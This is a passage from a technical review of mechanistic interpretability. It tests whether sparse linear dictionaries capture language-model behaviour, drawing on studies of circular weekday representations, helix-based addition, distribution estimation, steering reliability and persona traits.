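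Probability passed steadily from each day to the next along the curve, but on the straight path it jumped between days that are not neighbours. By Wurgaft and colleagues' measure, outputs on the straight path were about 2.7 times as far from the model's normal outputs as those on the curve for weekdays, and about three times as far for months. They also searched for activations that would move the outputs through their normal range in order. For weekdays, those activations followed the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight path.

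This is weaker evidence for a single curved feature than it looks, because layer 28 is close to the output, where an activation translates fairly directly into scores for the seven words. Almost any smooth path past the seven points should therefore produce smooth changes in probability. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) intervened at layer 2 instead, so the remaining layers could process the changed activation. The model's behaviour then changed in steps. Moving the activation a given distance had little effect near a day but a large effect between two days.

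Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly a small change at layer 2 affects layer 28, at many points in and around the circle. Sensitivity was lowest near the seven days, in regions that extended inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel. They interpret this pattern as a sign of seven discrete states, because earlier studies found that models are usually less sensitive around activations that occur naturally. Part of the pattern comes from the seven words' own output scores, but a weaker version remained after they excluded all weekday words from the output. They acknowledge that researchers do not yet fully understand why such regions exist.

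If points between the days mean something, some ordinary input should also land there. Gupta and colleagues tried two candidates.

**Time of day** shifts a weekday's position on the circle only slightly. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moves it towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts with clock times, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Of the variation between hours, 99.8% lay outside the plane of the circle. When the prompt asked the model for an hour, moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the answer by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far along the direction outside the plane that separates late from early made the answer 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours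 later.

Uncertainty was the other candidate. In prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near one day's spoke, the line from the centre to that day, and moved 21 to 27% closer to the centre when the two days were equally likely. Once the prompt favoured the other day, most activations lay along that day's spoke instead. This fits separate features that exclude each other, with one active at reduced strength. A single curved feature might have placed the activation along the arc between the two days, and a mixture of two straight features would have placed it on the straight line between them.

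Gupta and colleagues then looked for points between the days in ordinary web text. The activations filled much of the plane, but most of the spread came from the preceding words, which moved all seven days together. To remove this effect, they replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation across the seven versions, which left seven distinct clusters.

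For weekdays, the best current evidence favours seven discrete states arranged in a circle. Weekdays are themselves discrete, so this does not rule out continuous curves elsewhere. Release dates are a better candidate for a continuous curve. But when Modell moved activations along the time curve in Llama 2-7b, the model's answers were whole years, so the result does not show whether points between two years mean anything. A test equivalent to the time-of-day test would move a song's activation part of the way from 1971 to 1972, then ask the model for the month of release.

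### Removing the correlations

Another approach is to change the training data and see whether the circle survives. Karkada and colleagues removed the co-occurrences between months, which altered only 144 entries in a table covering the whole vocabulary, and the circle survived in the word embeddings. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

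The result shows that an experimenter who wanted to delete the correlations from a language model's training text would also have to deal with "ski", "beach", "hurricane" and every other seasonal word. It would be easier to start with invented words. Prieto and colleagues' small networks already show that either correlations or the task can be enough to produce a circle, since one appeared when the data had correlations but the task didn't need a circle, and also when the task needed one but the data had no correlations.

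To test whether co-occurrence or the needs of the task causes the circle, one could train a language model on text in which twelve invented words co-occur in one cyclic order, while the arithmetic questions about them use a different order. A circle in the text's order would suggest that co-occurrence is the cause, and a circle in the questions' order would suggest that the task is. Judging by Llama-3.1-8B, the order may depend on which token is examined, with one order at the words themselves and the other at the token where the model computes its answer.

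## Which model behaviours a sparse linear description probably misses

A sparse dictionary can lack a latent for something the model does, split one variable among many latents, or contain a latent whose label fits only some of its effects. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of a model these failures affect, partly because researchers measure what is missing in ways that cannot be compared.

### Three measures of what is missing

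Shi and colleagues collect published figures for several models and warn against treating them as estimates of one quantity.

| Measure | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activation variance that the dictionary rebuilds | Claude 3 Sonnet | At least 65% |
| Share of influence on the output that passes only through latents | An 18-layer language model | 61% with cross-layer transcoders, 37% with per-layer ones |
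| Share of prompts for which the researchers found the explanation satisfying | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About a quarter |

The second row comes from attribution graphs, which map the steps leading to one output on one prompt. Researchers build these graphs by replacing the model's MLPs with transcoders and recording how strongly each active latent affects the others. Whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce enters the graph as an error node, so the graph always matches the model's output, even when the latents explain little of it. The replacement score is the share of influence from input to output that doesn't pass through an error node.

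A cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and writes to all later ones, so a single latent can replace a chain of similar latents. The cross-layer and per-layer transcoders in the table each had 10 million latents in total. The share of individual connections that avoid error nodes was similar, at 0.80 for cross-layer and 0.78 for per-layer transcoders, but the average path had 2.3 steps for cross-layer and 3.7 for per-layer. If each step avoided errors independently, the scores would be 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the reported 0.61 and 0.37. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from shorter paths, which may skip steps that the model takes.

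The figure for prompts is based on the researchers' judgement, and they called it difficult to quantify. It also depends on which prompts they tried.

### Why variance is a poor guide

Activation variance is the easiest of the three to measure, but a part of the activation with little variance can have a large effect on behaviour. The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic researchers in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), who looked for the part of an activation that a model can put into words. For each layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 they computed

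J = average of ∂(final activation) / ∂(activation at this layer),

where the average covers a thousand prompts and all later positions in the text. Multiplying the language-model head by J gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. A small step along that direction raises the model's tendency to produce the token, now or later. The researchers call these directions J-lens vectors.

They then computed vectors for whole concepts. For each concept, they recorded the activation after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They approximated each concept vector as a sum of 16 J-lens vectors with non-negative weights. This sum accounted for only 6 to 7% of a typical concept vector's variance.

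To compare the two parts, they asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped the chosen item's vector for that of another item. A second experiment used questions with an unstated middle step, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

| What they swapped | Naming an item: new item among the top five outputs | Two-step question: answer changed to match |
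|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors alone | 88% | 60% |
| J-lens part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-lens part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The first experiment favours the J-lens part in two ways. The researchers defined J-lens vectors by their effect on the output, so we would expect these vectors to control what the model says. They also rescaled every change to the same size, although a part with 6 to 7% of the variance makes up only about a quarter of the vector's length. The two-step questions are better evidence because "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. In that experiment, the J-lens part held about 10 to 15% of the variance, and most of the remainder's effect disappeared when the J-lens part could not change.

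Some behaviours do not depend on the J-lens part. When researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in that part, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In a character-counting task, the model gave the length of a line as 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke its lines.

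These results show that the share of variance a dictionary reconstructs is a poor guide to which behaviours it covers. A dictionary that reconstructed 93% of a concept vector could in principle omit the part that controls what the model says about that concept. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether existing dictionaries do this, and that the results come from proprietary models and have no known replication. The results don't count against sparse descriptions in general, because J-lens vectors are linear directions and only a few are strongly active at a time.

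### Behaviours graded by evidence

No overall figure is reliable, so asking which behaviours a sparse dictionary describes badly is more useful. The table lists the main candidates, starting with the best supported.

| Behaviour | Evidence | What a dictionary's user would probably see |
|---|---|---|
| Regulating confidence | Shown in trained models | A dense latent that favours no particular word |
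| Tracking position in the text | Shown in trained models | Dense latents with no topic |
| Counting characters | Shown in a trained model | Many fragments |
| Adding numbers | Shown in trained models | Many fragments |
| Estimating a distribution from examples | Shown in a small trained model | Fragments, or a latent with unexpected side effects |
| Binding properties to objects | Likely | The right properties without the pairing |
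| Choosing which earlier tokens to use | Likely | Nothing about why the model chose them |
| Traits that one direction steers unreliably | Likely | A latent that works on some prompts only |
| A steady tone or persona | Conjecture | Nothing, or only the exceptions |

In the experiments described earlier, sparse dictionaries helped researchers find the mechanisms behind confidence regulation, position tracking and character counting, so the dictionaries arguably did not miss these behaviours. But a user who saw only the list of active latents would not learn that one of them acts by changing the scale of the whole activation, or that ten others lie along one curve. Gurnee and colleagues also found that some counting latents split further according to the width of the line, so the number of latents can grow without the model doing anything more complicated.

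### Addition on a helix

Addition is the best example of a simple computation that looks complicated when described as a list of latents. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers between 0 and 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 possible problems correctly.

In GPT-J, activations for the numbers from 0 to 360 repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The direction of greatest variance also rose roughly in a straight line from 0 to 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined these patterns and added a period of 100 to represent a number a by

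a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A fixed linear map places these nine values in the model's activation space. With one period, the points would form a helix, which circles while the number rises steadily. With four periods, the same rise accompanies four circles.

This format turns addition into rotation, because the angle for a + b is the sum of the angles for a and b. For 36 + 59, the numbers lie at 216 and 324 degrees on the circle with period 10. These add to 540 degrees, the same position as 180, so the answer ends in 5. The circles with periods 2 and 5 show that the answer is odd and a multiple of 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles add to 342 degrees, which corresponds to 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on that circle, so the shorter periods supply the precision. The straight component distinguishes 95 from 195.

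Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J carries this out in four stages:

1. It represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A small number of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn this helix into scores for the possible answers.

The third stage requires multiplication, since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. An MLP can approximate these products.

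To test the representation, they gave the model a problem such as 12 + 59, replaced the activation at 12 with the helix's version of 36, and measured how much the score for 95 (36 + 59) rose. The table compares the helix with other replacements. Each replacement except the original activation uses nine components, and each figure is for the layer where that replacement worked best.

| Replacement | Add two numbers | Subtract 23 | Divide by 5, rounding down | Multiply by 1.5 |
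|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activation | 8.34 | 7.45 | 5.48 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| Principal components | 6.13 | 6.16 | 5.24 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.55 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the original activation. It also did better than the nine principal components, even though no other nine directions preserve more variance. Removing the helix's dimensions hurt performance about as much as removing the entire activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. But the principal components did better for division and multiplication, which suggests that the model also represents numbers in ways the helix does not capture.

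A sparse dictionary presents addition as a table of facts. Shi and colleagues describe an analysis with transcoders in which each sum had its own latent. Adding last digits alone would take 55 such latents, even if the order of the two numbers did not matter, while a single rotation covers every case. Someone using the dictionary could see that the model adds correctly and which latents it used, but might not notice the rule that connects them.

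A defender of sparse linear descriptions can reply that the model may use a lookup table. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention a competing account in which individual neurons implement a collection of heuristics instead of one algorithm. Both accounts could be partly true, since a neuron that responds to one range of angles on a circle also responds to a particular set of sums.

The helix is an argument against sparsity, because nearly all of its nine components are nonzero for nearly every number. It is still compatible with linearity, since the components are ordinary linear directions. A method that allowed a small group of directions to stay active together could describe them well.

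### Estimating a distribution from examples

The evidence against a linear description is stronger when a model estimates several quantities at once. Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, for example with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution.

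The activations formed one curve as the mean changed from 300 to 700, and another as the standard deviation changed from 20 to 200. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700, the model's estimate of the mean adjusted quickly. Its estimate of the standard deviation rose and then took about 300 tokens to settle, as one might expect if the model's uncertainty about the data had increased.

Linear probes could classify the mean as one of nine values with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last. But a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 worked less well on higher pairs of means, because the relevant direction changed along the curve. Sarfati and colleagues could also estimate the probe for a value such as 350 from the probes for its neighbours, which would make little sense for unrelated categories such as cats and raccoons.

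They then tried to change the model's estimate from 300 to 500. Moving the activation halfway along the straight line towards the average for 700 did shift the mean to 500, but it also made the predicted distribution much wider. Moving it along the curve changed the mean and kept the standard deviation close to 100. A user of a sparse dictionary could make the same mistake with a latent for high numbers, since increasing it might change the model's confidence as well as its estimate. (This is an extrapolation, because the study used averages and probes, not a dictionary.)

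The obvious defence is that the researchers chose the wrong variables, as others had with the black and white pieces in Othello. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the ideal score for the number x is

(μ/σ²) x − (1/2σ²) x²,

apart from a constant. A model could therefore represent every such distribution with just two straight directions, one for μ/σ² and one for 1/σ². This could explain why Sarfati and colleagues could not reproduce activations for arbitrary means and spreads by adding the two curves together.

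But the steering result is harder to explain this way. When σ is fixed, μ/σ² is proportional to μ, so the halfway point between the representations for 300 and 700 should give a mean of 500 with the same spread. It did not in the experiment, possibly because the model assigns too much probability to unlikely numbers. This error would barely affect the model's ordinary predictions, but averaging the scores of two distributions would make it visible.

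A better, more modest defence is that the curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so a latent can be accurate as long as its user makes only small changes to it. The evidence is also limited to lists of numbers, where the right answer is known. Sarfati and colleagues acknowledge that continuous quantities are harder to identify in ordinary text.

### Binding and attention

A sparse linear description is likely to miss binding, because a sum of latents doesn't necessarily record which properties belong together, such as green with the square and blue with the circle. Latents for binding IDs would help only if the user worked out what each ID referred to in a given prompt.

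The best defence of a sparse linear description is that transformers keep a separate activation for each token. If the "green" latent is active at the token "square", a user who examines latents token by token can see that the square is green. This works less well at the last token of a question, where the model may have to combine information about several objects. The studies of binding IDs moved whole activations and did not test dictionaries, so it is unclear how often a dictionary would lose the pairing between colour and object.

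Attribution graphs also fail to fully explain any behaviour that depends on selecting the right earlier token, because they keep the model's attention patterns fixed. They show what information a head moved but not why it took that information from one token rather than another. In the example of Pete, who loves jam, and Ann, who loves pie, the graph could trace the answer back to "Ann" without explaining how the model chose her over Pete.

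Freezing attention is a choice of method, and sparse latents could in principle explain selection too. If the current token has latents with values fₐ and directions wₐ, and an earlier token has values g_b and directions v_b, the head's score for the earlier token is

Σₐ Σ_b fₐ g_b (wₐᵀ A v_b),

where A is a fixed matrix for that head (leaving aside biases and normalisation). Each term shows how much one pair of latents contributed. But with 50 active latents at each token, there are 2,500 pairs for every earlier token and every head. In the counting task, a single rotation could stand in for such pairs. Nobody yet knows whether attention has a similarly simple description in most other cases.

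### Steering that works only on average

Steering tests whether one direction is enough to control a behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied this in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Each question had one answer that matched the trait being tested and one that did not. The steering vector was the average difference between the activations for the two answers, and adding it to the model's activations should make the matching answer more likely.

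Earlier work had found that steering vectors help on average but do nothing, or have the opposite effect, on some questions. Two measurements helped predict which traits Braun could steer reliably. One was directional agreement, or how similar each question's difference in activations between matching and non-matching answers was to the average difference. The other was how clearly the two sets of activations separated along the steering direction.

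Braun also derived steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt. They pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same traits. This suggests that the failures come from how the model represents the trait rather than how the prompts are worded. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates that representation.

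Low agreement between the average difference and the differences for individual questions could come from a curved representation, but also from a purely sparse one. Suppose a trait such as "seeks power" is really four unrelated features with perpendicular directions of equal length, and each question involves one of them, all four equally often. The average difference then has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to each feature's direction, even though every feature is perfectly linear. A dictionary would help here by separating the four features that the average mixed. Low agreement might also mean that the model hardly represents the trait at all.

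So far, dictionaries have not made steering reliable. Shi and colleagues report a comparison on Gemma 2 models that scored each method from 0 to 2 on how well the output expressed a concept while staying fluent and following instructions. Prompting scored 0.89, a small learned change to the model's representations scored 0.54, average-difference vectors 0.24 and sparse autoencoder latents 0.17. Stronger steering always made the model worse at following instructions.

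Part of the problem was the choice of latents. When a later study used labelled examples to select them, the latents performed nearly as well as the fine-tuning method used for comparison, but did not come close to prompting. A latent can also fail to activate when it should, even if its direction is right. In an artificial test that Shi and colleagues describe, 22 latents closely matched the direction of a known feature, but 2 of them never activated when that feature was present. In a deliberately damaged dictionary, up to 17 failed in this way.

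Poor steering is therefore weak evidence for curved representations. It does show that steering with a feature can fail on a particular response even when the feature has a convincing label and a good average effect.

### Steady tone or persona

The most speculative candidate is a trait that never changes, such as a model's usual politeness or its assistant persona. Suppose this trait adds the same vector cw to every activation, where w is a direction and c a constant. A sparse autoencoder adds the same bias, b_d, to every reconstruction, so adding cw to this bias reproduces the trait exactly without increasing the sparsity penalty. A latent for the trait would have to be active on every token and would add about c to the penalty each time. In an autoencoder that limits the number of active latents, it would always use up one of them. Training should therefore put the trait into the bias,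 and the user would see no latent for it.

The usual measures would not reveal the omission. A constant has no variance, so the dictionary could explain 100% of the variance without a latent for the trait. Shi and colleagues define a feature's recovery as the share of its variance that a decoder explains, which is undefined for a constant. But the constant can affect behaviour. For example, adding it to the input of a ReLU changes how much other input it takes to activate the neuron.

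A trait that is almost always present could produce a misleading latent. If the assistant persona is active on 98% of tokens, the sparsity penalty is lowest when the bias includes the persona and one latent subtracts it on the other 2%. The user would then find a latent for being out of character but none for the persona itself.

This argument is an inference from the autoencoder's equations, not an experimental finding, and it may apply to few real traits. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) lists speaker identity and emotional tone among the variables that language models track over long stretches of text. These variables are steady within a document but differ between documents, so a dictionary trained on varied text would have variation to learn from, while one trained only on conversations with the same assistant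 might not.

Defenders can add that a disposition matters most when something triggers it, and that it may be visible then. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a model before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. Afterwards, the J-lens vectors showed reactions such as empathy or concern about safety while the model was still reading a user's message. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but only 48.1% of them once the researchers added signs of harmful intent. Suppressing a single refusal latent raised accuracy to 93%.

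One could test the argument by training two versions of a model with different personas and fitting a dictionary to each version's activations on the same conversations. If the persona is in the bias, adding the difference between the two biases to one model's activations should make it behave more like the other. If the persona is in the latents, adding this difference should have little effect. The persona could also be in how the weights respond to particular inputs, in which case neither a latent nor a constant vector would capture it.

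### A test that could settle the question

Sparse, dense and curved descriptions can fit the same activations but predict different effects when a researcher changes an activation in a new way.

A fair comparison would begin with a behaviour and fit three descriptions of it to the same data: a set of sparse latents, a small group of dense directions, and a curve or surface. It would then test how well each description predicts changes in the model's output under interventions not used in the fitting. These could set a variable to values between those in the data, combine values in new ways, or change the same variable in a different task. In the experiment with normal distributions, for example, the dense description would predict that the straight path preserves the spread, while the curved description would predict that it does not.

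Kantamneni and Tegmark's comparison comes close to this test for addition. With nine components each, the helix preserved more of the model's behaviour than the principal components did. However, the comparison did not include a sparse dictionary, and the helix benefited from the researchers' knowledge that people write numbers in base 10. The helix's weaker results on division and multiplication show why the test should include tasks that were not used to devise the description.

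The descriptions would also need to be of equal size, but size can be measured in two ways. In a layer of width 4,096, storing the two directions for a circle takes 8,192 numbers, while storing 32 latents that tile it takes 131,072. But only one or two of those latents are active on any input, so the two descriptions may need similar amounts of information to specify a single activation. A comparison should report both measures. It should also draw its latents from a dictionary trained on general text, since a dictionary built for one task would lose the method's main advantage, its ability to find variables nobody thought to look for.

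The choice of behaviours matters just as much, since most of the known curves come from variables with an obvious order. A random sample of behaviours from ordinary text would better show how often each description predicts best. If sparse latents predicted most of the new interventions at equal complexity, the known curves would be exceptions. If they reconstructed the activations equally well but predicted the interventions worse, the sparse description would be missing how the latents relate to one another, and a larger dictionary would not add that.
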